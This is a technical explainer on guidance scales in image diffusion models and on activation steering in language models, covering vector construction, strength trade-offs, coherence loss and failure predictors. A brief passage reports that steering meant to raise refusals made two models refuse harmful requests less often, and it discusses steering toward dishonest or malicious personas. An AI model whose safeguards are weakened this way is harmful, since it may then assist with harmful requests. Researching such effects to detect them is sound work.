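Models sometimes omit an object even from a common combination such as "a cat and a dog", so rarity can't explain every missing object. In *Steer Away from Mode Collisions*, Dutta, Chen and colleagues (2025) suggest that some training pictures for such prompts show a large cat and a barely visible dog, so the model treats a picture dominated by the cat as a good match for the whole prompt.

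Their remedy favours pictures that are probable given the full prompt but not given either animal alone:

P(x) ∝ P(x | cat and dog) / (P(x | cat) × P(x | dog)).

Suppose a cat-dominated picture has a relative probability of 3 under the full prompt, 2 under "a cat" and 0.5 under "a dog", while a balanced picture has 2, 0.5 and 0.5. The formula gives the cat-dominated picture a score of 3 / (2 × 0.5) = 3 and the balanced one 2 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 8. Dutta and colleagues apply an approximation of the formula during the first 20% of sampling, when the layout forms. The method depends on the full prompt giving reliable probabilities, because dividing by the single-animal probabilities also raises the scores of pictures in which neither animal is recognisable.

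### How the amount of guidance varies with the prompt

A famous painting and a giraffe playing basketball on roller skates probably don't need the same guidance scale. Koulischer, Handke and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models*, calculate the scale during sampling. They assume that the learned conditional distribution is a mixture of the true one, with weight π, and the unconditional one, with weight 1 − π. Removing the unconditional share gives a guidance scale of

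γ = r / (r − (1 − π)), with r = p(x | y) / p(x),

where r is how much more probable the prompt y makes the current noisy picture x. For Stable Diffusion 2 they set π to 0.85. The scale is then 1.02 when r is 10, 1.18 when r is 1, and 4 when r is 0.2. A picture that already fits the prompt gets almost no extra guidance, while one that fits poorly gets a strong push, up to a fixed limit.

The method estimates r by checking at each step whether the prediction with the prompt or the one without it came closer to the step the sampler took. This comparison is biased toward the prediction with the prompt, because that prediction partly determined the step, so the method subtracts a fixed amount from that prediction's tally.

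Koulischer and colleagues tried this on 60 prompts at four levels of difficulty, with 32 pictures per prompt. The easiest prompts described things the model had probably memorised, such as "The starry night by Van Gogh", followed by ordinary scenes, unlikely combinations, and scenes with many details. The average scale rose with difficulty, and the scale also varied between pictures for the same prompt. For a prompt about a snail on a green leaf, for example, it stayed low when the early predictions were good and rose when they were poor.

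This is good evidence that one fixed scale doesn't suit every prompt. It is weaker evidence that more guidance solves hard prompts, because the researchers did not measure how often the pictures for these prompts were correct. A high scale shows that the method gave the picture a low score for fit, which could also happen when the model can't draw the scene at any scale.

### Variety in the training data

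Sethi and colleagues studied what makes a model able to combine concepts. They trained small diffusion models from scratch on simple pictures of four shapes in eight colours, leaving out some of the 32 combinations. Every shape and every colour still appeared in training, so the test was whether the models could draw the combinations that had been left out.

With about 15,000 training pictures in each case, the results were:

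| Combinations in training | Pictures per combination | Unseen combinations drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 32 | 1,875 | 38% |
| 16 of 32 | about 940 | 90% |
| 24 of 32 | 625 | 100% |

Adding more pictures of the same combinations did not consistently improve accuracy on unseen ones. Accuracy was about 40% when each shape appeared in an average of two colours, and 100% with six or more colours per shape. A likely reason is that a model trained on squares in only two colours can treat each colour of square as a separate thing, which becomes harder as the number of colours grows.

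Even a plainly trained model can therefore sometimes generate a combination it has never seen. Soiffer and colleagues' hardest settings had few or no examples of any combination, while the best models here had seen 24 combinations. If the goal is to generate snowy beaches, training on pictures of snow in many other unusual places may help more than adding thousands of pictures of snowy mountains.

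Combinations of shape and number of objects are an exception to the rule. Their accuracy stayed low even when training covered 75% of the combinations, mostly because the objects touched and merged. Results also varied greatly between training runs, especially in the 8-combination case, where the standard deviation was as large as the average. The models had about 22 million parameters and drew pictures 64 pixels wide, so the threshold of six colours may not apply to photographs.

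### How current commercial models do

The tests of DCR and CI-Diff used only open models, several of them old. Newer open models are better at some basic skills. Sethi and colleagues prompted eight open models to place a red circle in one of nine positions. Stable Diffusion 1.5 placed it correctly 11.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, and FLUX.2 klein did so 89.4% of the time. None of the eight followed requests for a particular size.

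Commercial models handle many counterfactual scenes well. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) tested Nano Banana Pro, GPT-Image-1.5, Seedream 5.0 and several open models on ordinary prompts, prompts that state an impossible or unusual result, and prompts that require the model to infer what the result would look like. The commercial models scored clearly higher than the open ones, and Nano Banana Pro kept strong scores on both kinds of counterfactual prompt. Across the models, scores were lower when the prompt did not state the result. Qwen-Image, an open model, did well on ordinary prompts but had no matching advantage on counterfactual ones.

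Even the best systems still do poorly on harder prompts. *GenOlympiad* (2026) tests nine abilities, including counterfactual instructions, accurate text and physical consistency, with prompts chosen to be at the limit of what current models can do. Nano Banana Pro had the best overall score of the commercial image models without rewritten prompts, but it scored only 23.9 out of 100 under strict marking and 40.0 under relaxed marking. It was among the strongest on counterfactual instructions. The overall scores cover all nine abilities, so they don't show how often a model fails on rare combinations.

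When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, the strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0. A smaller rewriting model, PromptEnhancer-32B, brought almost no improvement. At least some of the failures came from not working out what the picture should contain, because the same image model could draw the scene once the prompt described it well. A detailed description of the intended result is therefore worth trying before concluding that a commercial model can't produce a combination.

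## Steering a language model's internal activations

In activation steering, the strength α of the added vector works much like an image generator's guidance scale, and setting it too high also degrades the output. When Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues steered a 3-billion-parameter model towards the topic of carrots, it repeatedly wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" (*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, 2026).

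### Building the vector

Most researchers build the vector as a difference of means. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, do it like this:

1. Collect 500 responses that show the trait and 500 that show its opposite, or that have nothing to do with it.
2. Run each response through the network, record the activations at one layer, and average them over the tokens.
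3. Average the results within each set, which gives μ₊ for the responses with the trait and μ₋ for the others. The steering vector is v = μ₊ − μ₋.
4. When the model processes a new prompt, replace each activation h at that layer with h + αv.

A real activation has thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If μ₊ is (3, 1) and μ₋ is (1, 2), then v is (2, −1). Adding αv to the activation (0, 4) gives (2, 3) at α = 1 and (10, −1) at α = 5.

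The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common, such as being in English, but any unintended difference between them stays in the vector. If the answers with emojis also happen to be shorter and breezier than the answers without, the vector will make the model's answers shorter and breezier too. This is a simple way for steering to overgeneralize.

Values of the steering strength α from different studies are not comparable, because the vectors differ in length and enter the network at different layers. An α of 5 may be extreme in one study and barely noticeable in another.

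### How a word's probability rises, peaks and falls

Suppose a model is about to complete the sentence "I feel", and the candidates "fine", "happy" and "ecstatic" have logits of 2, 1 and −2. Each unit of α from a vector for joy raises these logits by 0, 1 and 2. Softmax then gives these probabilities:

| | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 72% | 47% | 21% | 6% | 0.2% |
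| happy | 27% | 47% | 58% | 47% | 12% |
| ecstatic | 1% | 6% | 21% | 47% | 88% |

The logit of "happy" never stops rising. Its probability falls after α = 2 because "ecstatic" gains faster. If sᵢ is the amount by which each unit of α raises the logit of token i, its probability changes at the rate

dpᵢ/dα = pᵢ (sᵢ − s̄), with s̄ = Σⱼ pⱼsⱼ.

A token therefore gains probability as long as its slope sᵢ is above the average slope s̄. Steering moves probability towards tokens with larger slopes, so the average keeps rising. It eventually exceeds every slope except the largest.

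Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that nearly every token follows this pattern in a simplified language model. In their model, each token belongs to exactly one concept, each context contains tokens from only one concept, and the network has learned the training probabilities perfectly. The slope of a token z is then

M(z) = average of ln p(z | context with the trait) − average of ln p(z | context without it),

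apart from a constant that is the same for all tokens and so has no effect. A token that is 20 times as probable in joyful contexts as in the others has a slope of ln 20, or about 3. Only the tokens with the largest slope rise forever, and only those with the smallest slope always fall. Tokens that belong to the target concept peak at a higher α than all other tokens, so there is a range of strengths at which unrelated words are already fading while words for joy are still gaining.

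The probability of the whole concept rises along an S-shaped curve without peaking. If "happy" and "ecstatic" both count as joy, their combined probability is 28% at α = 0, 79% at α = 2 and 99.8% at α = 5. Scores on a test that only checks for joy would therefore keep rising even as the model's output narrowed to a single word.

Real networks have more layers after the point where the steering vector is added, and they rescale the activations before computing the logits. This rescaling makes the logits level off as α grows. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits approach values that depend only on the vector, so at a very large α the model assigns nearly the same next-token probabilities whatever the prompt.

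Their experiments on eleven language models mostly agree with the theory. Most of the tokens they tracked rose in probability, peaked and fell, while a few came to dominate. At α = 200, the most probable tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics. The share of responses that showed the concept usually followed the S-shaped curve. The exceptions occurred when a dash or a full stop became the most probable token, which a theory about concepts would not predict.

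### Linear benefit and quadratic cost

Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. For small α, Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that the average loss rises by ½Vα², where V is the variance of the slopes under the unsteered probabilities. In the example V is 0.23, so a strength of 0.5 raises the loss by about 0.03 nats, and a strength of 0.25 raises it by about a quarter of that. The unsteered model already has the lowest possible loss, so the loss curve is flat at α = 0 and the increase has no term proportional to α. On a million tokens of web text, the loss of real models had the same U shape near zero and levelled off at high strengths.

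Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, compare the cost with the benefit. They score behaviour from −1, when every answer is bad, to 1, when every answer is good. If the steering cleanly separates good answers from bad ones in the final layer, the score is at least

tanh(kα + arctanh(B₀)),

where B₀ is the score without steering and k depends on how well the vector separates the answers. This curve is close to a straight line in the middle and flattens as it approaches 1.

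They define helpfulness as the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question, and assume that the vector pushes the logits of the possible answers in random directions. Suppose there are two equally probable wrong answers, and the vector raises the logit of one by x and lowers the other by x. Their combined weight in softmax changes by a factor of (exp(x) + exp(−x))/2, which is about 1 + x²/2 when x is small. The two pushes nearly cancel, leaving an increase proportional to x². The wrong answers gain 0.5% in weight at x = 0.1 and 54% at x = 1.

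Both results are bounds, so the behaviour could improve faster and helpfulness could fall faster than the formula predicts. In tests on Llama 2 13B, the measured curves had roughly the predicted shapes. A steering strength of 2.5 was enough to turn the behaviour score from negative to positive, with a moderate loss of correct answers on subjects such as international law and medical genetics.

If, to use invented numbers, steering at strength α brings a gain of 0.10α and a loss of 0.01α² on the same scale, the net benefit is 0.10α − 0.01α². It peaks at 0.25 when α = 5 and returns to zero at α = 10. Whenever the gain is proportional to α and the loss to α², the best strength is half the break-even strength. An operator who raises α until the answers are plainly worse than before has therefore gone about twice as far as necessary. In practice, it is hard to put the gain and loss on the same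 scale, because someone has to decide how many wrong answers a friendlier tone is worth.

The line and the parabola only hold for small α. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from double spacing to impersonating Albert Einstein, at strengths from 1 to 20. Trait scores typically peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell, although a few formatting habits benefited from stronger steering. Neither theory predicts this fall, probably because both describe probabilities, whereas the scores come from a judge who reads the whole text. A judge wouldn't think a string of disconnected words sounded like a pirate, even if many of them were nautical.

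### How much damage researchers have measured

In Bas and Novak's tests, steered answers averaged 49 out of 100 for coherence and 44 for relevance to the question. When a prompt described the same behaviour instead, answers averaged about 88 for coherence and about 80 for relevance. The averages cover all trials, apparently including steering strengths well past the best one, so they probably overstate the damage at a well-chosen strength.

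Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. It uses a sparse autoencoder rather than a difference of means. The autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into many narrow features, and Auto Steer adjusts the features that distinguish examples of the requested behaviour. The researchers requested 14 behaviours, such as being funny or concise, while two Llama models answered 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. A judge model rated coherence from 1 to 5.

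| | Correct, 8B model | Coherence, 8B | Correct, 70B model | Coherence, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 64.1% | 4.57 | 85.5% | 4.95 |
| Prompt | 66.2% | 4.62 | 86.9% | 4.95 |
| Auto Steer | 46.3% | 2.24 | 73.4% | 3.89 |
| Prompt and Auto Steer | 52.9% | 2.52 | 79.0% | 4.41 |

The damage depended heavily on the behaviour. With Auto Steer, the 8B model got 61% right when steered to be concise, 32% when steered to be humorous, and 25% when steered to be educational, the rate expected from guessing among four options. Some of these errors were formatting errors, because an answer without the required tag counted as wrong.

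In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) got a very different result on the same exam. They steered two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters towards six personas, such as evil, humorous and chronically helpless. For five of the six, MMLU scores changed by no more than half a point, even at strengths where the models' ordinary writing had become incoherent. The two studies used different steering methods, and the task may have differed too. Sprejer and colleagues made the models reason in writing before answering, which lets small errors build up. MMLU tests often ask only for a letter, which a model can get right even when it is unable to write a paragraph.

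Izawa and colleagues also found that coherence collapsed at lower strengths, and more steeply, when they pushed a model towards an extreme persona than when they pushed it away from one. This would be expected if coherence collapses because steering pushes towards outputs that are improbable under the model, since an assistant's default is much closer to a neutral persona than to a malicious or helpless one. A strength that safely removes a trait may be far too high for adding it.

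Jack Lindsey of Anthropic described similar behaviour in a 2025 study of introspection. He added vectors for single concepts to the activations of Claude models and asked the models whether they noticed an unusual thought. They reported nothing unusual when the vector was too weak, and when it was too strong their answers contained hallucinations or were dominated by the concept. With a strong vector for dust, one model reported a tiny speck as if it could see it.

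Perplexity, a common check on fluency, misses much of this damage. It measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and developers often treat a low value as a sign of fluent writing. But repetition also lowers perplexity, since a sentence like the one about carrots becomes very predictable after a few repeats. Macocco and colleagues found no correlation between perplexity and a judge's ratings of fluency. The share of different words in a text, which takes one line of code to compute, had a correlation of 0.81 with those ratings.

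### Whether the activations have left the manifold

The usual explanation for the damage, though hard to confirm, is that steering pushes activations off-manifold, into a region the later layers weren't trained on. Prompts can't do this, which would explain why they do so little harm.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turn the idea into a formula. They assume that an activation's usefulness to the later layers decays with distance from the nearest ordinary activations on the line of steering,

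D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−p),

where α₀ is the strength at which the line meets the ordinary region, and L and p set how fast usefulness decays. To test it, they compare two answers to the same question, one with the trait and one without. The ratio of the two probabilities shows the model's preference for the trait, and their sum shows how probable the model still finds any sensible answer. Both quantities followed the formula closely as α changed, with R² above 0.95 in most cases, where 1 is a perfect fit.

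This is weak evidence for the explanation, because nobody measured the distance to the ordinary region. The curve for sensible answers has eight adjustable parameters, so it could fit many smooth humps. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also derive, without mentioning a manifold, a loss that rises with the square of α and then levels off.

*PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers recorded the activations of three models with about 2,000 personas and estimated that these activations lie near a curved surface of 15 to 23 dimensions, inside a space of several thousand. A straight line between two points on a curved surface leaves the surface. For example, if two points are a quarter-turn apart on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the line between them is only 0.71 from the centre. The researchers therefore compared two ways of producing intermediate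 personas: moving along the straight line between two personas, and moving through a chain of neighbouring personas that follows the surface.

The curved path raised the consistency of Llama's answers from 0.58 to 0.72 on the pairs of personas where the surface bends most, while the two methods did about equally well where it is nearly flat. The off-manifold explanation predicts this pattern. The consistency score measures how similar a persona's answers are to one another, so a model that kept repeating one sentence would score very well, but human raters also found the dialogues from the curved path more natural (3.82 against 3.41 out of 5). The experiment varied the path between two personas but not the steering strength, so it shows that leaving the surface does some harm, but not that this causes the collapse at a high α.

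Length is the simplest measure of how far steering moves an activation, but the evidence that it predicts how well steering works is mixed. In *PersonaManifold*, adjusting the strength to the lengths of the two personas' vectors raised consistency only from 0.69 to 0.72. Bas and Novak found that the separation between the positive and negative examples did not predict how well steering worked across the 50 behaviours (r = −0.045). However, they describe this separation as a difference in activations in one place and a difference in trait scores in another, so it may not be the vector's length. Even if it is, a comparison between behaviours can't show that moving an activation further is harmless for any one behaviour, and raising α clearly does damage.

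The strongest evidence against a simple distance explanation comes from Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*. They estimated how strongly a model's output reacts to a small change of the steering vector in each direction, using the second derivatives of the loss on a target token. Most directions have little effect. In a few sharp directions, a tiny change has a large effect that varies erratically from one prompt to the next. Their method removes the part of the vector that lies in the 15 sharpest directions, e₁ to e₁₅:

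v_clean = v − Σᵢ (v · eᵢ) eᵢ.

This part typically makes up 1 to 5% of the vector's squared length. When it makes up 4%, removing it shortens the vector by only 2% and turns it by less than 12 degrees. Yet this cleaning improved the results in all 25 tests on generated text. At one layer of Mistral 7B, the score for positive sentiment rose from 0.67 to 0.97. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing 2.6% of the squared length cut the KL divergence from the unsteered model to a third or a quarter of its original value of about 19 nats.

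Two vectors can therefore move an activation almost equally far in almost the same direction and do very different amounts of damage. The off-manifold explanation could still be right if the sharp directions are the quickest ways out of the ordinary region. The sharp directions do barely overlap with the directions in which activations vary most, but neither do random directions overlap much with those, so this doesn't settle whether the explanation is right. The 25 tests used classifiers for the intended behaviour and didn't rate coherence directly, but they do show that a small amount of noise in a vector can matter more than the vector's length.

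This also helps explain why, when Bas and Novak built a vector for a vegan persona from more examples, they could steer the model more strongly before its writing collapsed, even though the separation between the two sets of examples shrank. Averaging over 100 examples instead of 10 reduces random noise in the vector to about a third, so less noise is likely to fall in a sharp direction.

### Steering compared with prompting

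In June 2026, Macocco and colleagues published the most systematic comparison of ways to steer a language model. They took four models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each in base and instruction-tuned versions, and tried to make them write about each of 60 concepts in response to neutral requests such as "Tell a story". They compared prompting, light fine-tuning on 400 sentences about the concept, and three kinds of activation steering. In a separate test, they tried to stop the models from producing toxic text.

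Prompting and fine-tuning were better than steering at adding a concept, and they produced more fluent text. All three kinds of steering were better than either alternative at removing toxicity. One possible reason is that the test prompts were designed to provoke toxic replies, and a model can give the provocation more weight than an instruction to be polite. Steering changes the activations directly, so it doesn't depend on the model following such an instruction.

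The instruction-tuned models hardly responded when the researchers steered them towards a concept, and their text was mostly indistinguishable from unsteered text. But Izawa and colleagues steered instruction-tuned models strongly enough to ruin their writing, and Azizi and colleagues changed the sentiment of three such models. The studies differ in steering strength, in how they built their vectors and in what they steered towards. The target could matter because a model can express a personality in any story, but has to change the subject to write about carrots. Testing the same models at a wider range of strengths would show whether stronger steering works on them.

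In Bas and Novak's results, too, how well steering works depends on the type of trait. On personality traits such as extraversion, steering scored 90.8 and prompting the same model scored 87.9. On public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. A prompt that names Marie Curie lets the model use what it knows about her, including radium and Paris, while a steering vector seems to change mostly the manner of the answer.

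Combining prompting with Auto Steer gave no consistent advantage. In the Auto Steer study, the 8B model showed the requested behaviour most strongly with both, but its coherence remained poor. The 70B model showed the behaviour less strongly with both than with Auto Steer alone. A prompt is the better first choice for adding a topic or a well-known character. Steering makes more sense for suppressing something that prompts fail to suppress, or for adjusting a trait by degrees.

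### Whether larger models tolerate less steering

There is no good evidence that the usable range of α narrows as models grow. In the Auto Steer study, steering reduced the larger model's MMLU score by 12 percentage points and the smaller model's by 18. Coherence fell by about 1 point in the larger model and more than 2 in the smaller one. But the study didn't vary the steering strength, so its results don't show where the usable range begins or ends for either model.

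Macocco and colleagues tested models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that steering had less effect in the larger ones. The range of usable strengths could be narrower in larger models, or it could lie at higher strengths. To find out which, researchers would have to sweep α in several sizes of one model family and measure, for each size, the strength at which the trait first appears and the strength at which the writing collapses. The ratio between them would give the width of the range regardless of the scale of α. None of these studies reports this ratio, and none tests a model with more than 70 billion parameters.

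### Methods that aim to keep the text coherent

Izawa and colleagues reduce the damage by changing where the vector enters the network, rather than by cleaning the vector. Steering usually acts on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, so it can disturb anything that later layers read from that total. The researchers instead steer attention heads, which are small components that move information between tokens. In each of their two main models, they found three heads that contribute most to a persona. Steering only these heads gave the best trade-off between trait expression and coherence in 20 of 24 comparisons. For the humorous persona in Qwen2.5 7B, the average trait score within an acceptable range of coherence rose from 17.8 to 60.7. Two larger models with different designs had such heads in several layers, so finding them may take more work as models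 grow.

*Why Steering Works* proposes a method called SPLIT, which trains the vector instead of computing it as a difference of means. The loss rewards the model for preferring the answer with the trait, but it also keeps both answers probable so that the model can still write sensible text of either kind. On a combined score for the concept, the instructions and fluency, from 0 to 2, SPLIT reached 1.65 on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier training method and 1.06 for a difference of means. Most of the improvement over the difference of means therefore comes from training the vector. On Qwen2.5 7B, SPLIT was only 0.01 ahead of the earlier training method.

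Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, steer only the tokens whose activations fall below a boundary. They measure each activation's position ρ along the steering direction and find the boundary m that best separates, for example, honest from dishonest answers. If ρ is below m, the method moves the activation by 2α(m − ρ) along that direction. At α = 1, this reflects the activation across the boundary. If m is 0, an activation at −3 moves to 3, one at −0.5 moves to 0.5, and one at 2 stays at 2.

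They tested this on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B, using system prompts that told the model to be dishonest or dismissive. In single replies from Llama, coherence stayed at about 87 to 95 out of 100 with both the selective method and ordinary steering with a fixed α. The researchers had chosen each method's layer and strength from settings that kept coherence close to normal, so these scores show that a good setting exists but don't show that finding one requires the selective method. The selective method did preserve general abilities better than fixed steering, and it produced much less repetition in long conversations.

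These methods act on different parts of the process, so they could probably work together, but none of the studies compares them all on the same models and traits. A developer needs to retest the model's safeguards after using any of them, because Azizi and colleagues found that two models refused harmful requests less often after ordinary steering meant to make them refuse more.

The developer still has to choose the steering strength, α. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which the output collapses onto a few words or stops depending on the prompt, then searching below it for the strongest effect that keeps the loss of quality within a fixed limit. The best value differs between prompts, so some researchers try to predict the outcome from the model's hidden states. A single value for all prompts should therefore leave some margin. The developer should measure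 the loss of quality on full-length answers, because multiple-choice scores and perplexity can both look normal after the writing has broken down.

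## Signals that predict whether steering will fail

A steering strength that suits one prompt can be too weak or too strong for the next. Researchers usually find the right strength by generating a full answer at every candidate strength and having a judge evaluate each one, which takes a lot of time and computation. They have therefore looked for signals they can compute before the model generates anything, or after its first few tokens.

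### Predicting the outcome from the first few tokens

Fan and colleagues built ASTEER, a dataset of 1.4 million steered answers. They steered three small models from the Qwen3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 families, with about 2 to 3 billion parameters each, towards 150 concepts on 50 everyday prompts. Fifty of the concepts concern surface form, such as writing in capitals, fifty concern manner, such as asking a clarifying question, and fifty concern personas, topics and overall framing. The researchers used both difference-of-means vectors and vectors from a linear classifier trained to recognise the concept in the activations. GPT-5-nano labelled each answer as under-steered, successful or over-steered, and its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels on a sample of 600.

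Only 11% to 23% of answers succeeded, depending on the model and the kind of vector. These averages include strengths that were far too weak or far too strong, so they understate the success rate at a well-chosen strength. But no single strength worked well across all concepts and prompts, because the workable range varied so much. For some concepts, a small increase in α was enough to go from under-steering to over-steering. Surface form was the hardest to steer, with success rates of 7% to 15%, compared with 13% to 30% for manner.

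The researchers then trained a predictor, SteerBoost, which works as follows:

1. Generate the first six tokens with the steering vector applied.
2. Run the same tokens through the model without the vector, so that any difference in the activations comes from the steering.
3. At four of the tokens and seven layers, measure how far the activation has moved, how much of its original direction it keeps, and how closely both the activation and the change in it point along the steering vector.
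4. Add the changes in these measurements from token to token, the length of the vector, and α.
5. Feed everything into an ensemble of decision trees, which gives a probability for each of the three outcomes.

Fan and colleagues score the predictor by macro-F1. For each label, precision is the share of the predictions with that label that are right, and recall is the share of the true cases that the predictor finds. The two combine into

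F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Suppose 50% of answers are over-steered, 30% under-steered and 20% successful. A predictor that always answers "over-steered" is right half the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.22.

For difference-of-means vectors, SteerBoost reached a macro-F1 of about 0.80 on new prompts for concepts it had trained on, and 0.69 to 0.72 on 30 new concepts. For the other kind of vector, it scored lower, at 0.68 to 0.74 on trained concepts and 0.65 to 0.69 on new ones. It was better at detecting over-steering than at recognizing success. It found 87% to 93% of the over-steered answers, but mistook 20% to 37% of the successful ones for under-steered.

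The lower score, on new concepts, is the better guide to practical use. On the Llama model, the trees reached a macro-F1 of 0.78 on known concepts using only α and the length of the vector, compared with 0.80 using all the features. Vectors for different concepts have different lengths, so the length probably lets the trees distinguish known concepts and match each one to the strengths that suited it. On new concepts, the trees scored only 0.64 with those two features but 0.72 with the full set, so the activation measurements also help predict failures for new concepts. Most of the useful information came from the first two tokens, and the direction in which steering moved the activations mattered more than the distance.

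An imperfect predictor can still save a lot of work in choosing the steering strength α. SteerBoost runs its short test at every strength and ranks the strengths by their predicted chance of success. The model then writes full answers at up to 20 of the top-ranked strengths, stopping when the judge accepts one. This found a working strength about 98% as often as an exhaustive search did, while generating about 11% as many tokens. It needed about 40% as many tokens as a search that starts at the weakest strength and stops at the first success, which is a fairer comparison. Both methods still need a judge to confirm the result.

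### Checking a concept before steering

Some concepts can't be steered with a difference of means at any strength, and a developer can screen for them without steering. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final step, the one that turns activations into logits, to an earlier layer's activations. A layer's linear accessibility is the share of prompts for which the logit lens gives the correct next token the highest probability, such as "France" after "Paris is the capital of". If this share is close to zero at every layer, the final step doesn't decode the concept directly from the activations, so adding a vector for the concept is unlikely to make the right token more probable.

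Across 24 concepts, each with two possible answers, the highest accessibility at any layer predicted how much steering could raise the target token's probability. The rank correlation was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures. Among concepts with an accessibility above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the models and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three.

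The check also helps to choose which layer to steer. When Billa steered Gemma 2 2B towards Paris at layer 22, the model completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering at the middle layer, a common default, had no effect.

The separation between activations for examples with and without a concept is a less dependable signal. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that datasets with better separation were easier to steer, but Bas and Novak found no such relationship across their 50 behaviours. Billa's results suggest one reason for the disagreement. A trained classifier could separate the examples with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering did nothing at early layers because the information there was not in a form that the final step could use. Braun and colleagues also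 found that steering works better when the individual pairs of examples give similar directions, which a developer can check while building the vector.

These checks apply to a concept as a whole, but individual prompts can behave differently. In many of the datasets in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half the inputs. Sometimes the result depended on whether the desired answer was option A or B. Billa's check also covers only single-token answers, so it can't directly assess a persona or a tone.

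### Setting the strength by distance

In-Distribution Steering doesn't predict the outcome of a fixed strength. It chooses a new strength at every token and layer, according to how far the current activation lies from a set of reference activations. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method in *In-Distribution Steering*, take the reference activations from prompts on which the model already shows the desired behaviour. They keep only the main directions of variation, enough to cover 40% of the variance, and measure the Mahalanobis distance

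d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

where μ is the average of the reference activations and Σ describes how widely they spread in each direction. A step counts for more in a direction where the reference activations hardly vary. The method sets a limit, ε, that 95% of the reference activations fall within. It then uses the largest α that keeps h + αv within the limit or, if no α does, the one that comes closest to the average.

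Suppose only two directions remain, μ is (4, 0), the spread is 1 in each direction, ε is 2 and v is (2, 0). An activation at (0, 0) gets α = 3, which moves it to (6, 0), the far edge of the region. An activation at (3, 0) is already inside the region and gets α = 1.5. Steering cannot bring an activation at (0, 3) into the region, so it gets α = 2, which brings it as close as possible to μ.

Vogels and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Their score measures the change in how often the model shows the desired behaviour. A score of 0.5 means that steering removed half of the failures, and −0.2 means that it reduced the number of successes by a fifth. They also measured perplexity, the exponential of the average of −ln p over a text's tokens, where p is the probability that a language model gives each token. If every token had a probability of 1/5, the perplexity would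 be 5. These are the averages over three open-ended writing tasks and all six models:

| | Steering score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| Fixed strength of 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Fixed strength of 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |

MERA, an earlier method that also adapts the steering strength to each activation, did badly mostly because its text collapsed on the refusal task. The comparison puts MERA at a disadvantage, because Vogels and colleagues had calibrated it on sorting spam from ordinary text messages.

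The advantage of In-Distribution Steering over a fixed strength is also less certain than it appears from the table. On the refusal task, a fixed strength of 1 did almost as well as In-Distribution Steering (0.84 against 0.86) and had a lower perplexity. In Gemma 2 2B, In-Distribution Steering applied 1.5 to 4 times as much steering as the fixed strength of 1, averaged over layers and tokens, so some of its lead may come from steering harder or at more layers. Raising the fixed strength to 1.5 didn't help on average, which is evidence that strength alone doesn't explain the lead. A fixed strength tuned separately for each behaviour would be a stronger baseline.

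The distance measure ignores some directions, because the method discards 60% of the variance before computing it. The sharp directions that Azizi and colleagues found so damaging barely overlap with the main directions of variation. A vector could therefore stay within the distance limit and still push the model along a sharp direction.

### Prior probability, perplexity and divergence

A developer can estimate the prior probability of a trait by generating a hundred answers without steering and counting how many show it. If most do, steering is unnecessary. If almost none do, weak steering will probably have too little effect, because it changes a token's probability in proportion to that token's current probability.

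The prior probability poorly predicts the effect of stronger steering. Strong steering took "ecstatic" from 1% to 88% in the "I feel" example, and a prompt can also make a very unlikely token the most likely. Steering may also have little effect on a fairly probable token. In one of Billa's tests, it raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012, from about 0.4. Billa attributes this to a lack of room for improvement, but that isn't convincing because the probability could still have risen by 0.6. The prior probability also doesn't predict over-steering or overgeneralization.

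Perplexity can reveal over-steering that breaks a text into disconnected fragments. On the refusal task, MERA's perplexity reached 18 in Gemma 2 2B and 28 in Llama 3.1 8B, while the other methods' perplexity stayed between about 5 and 8 in both. The developer should compute perplexity with the unsteered model, because an over-steered model may assign high probability to its own broken output, such as a row of emojis.

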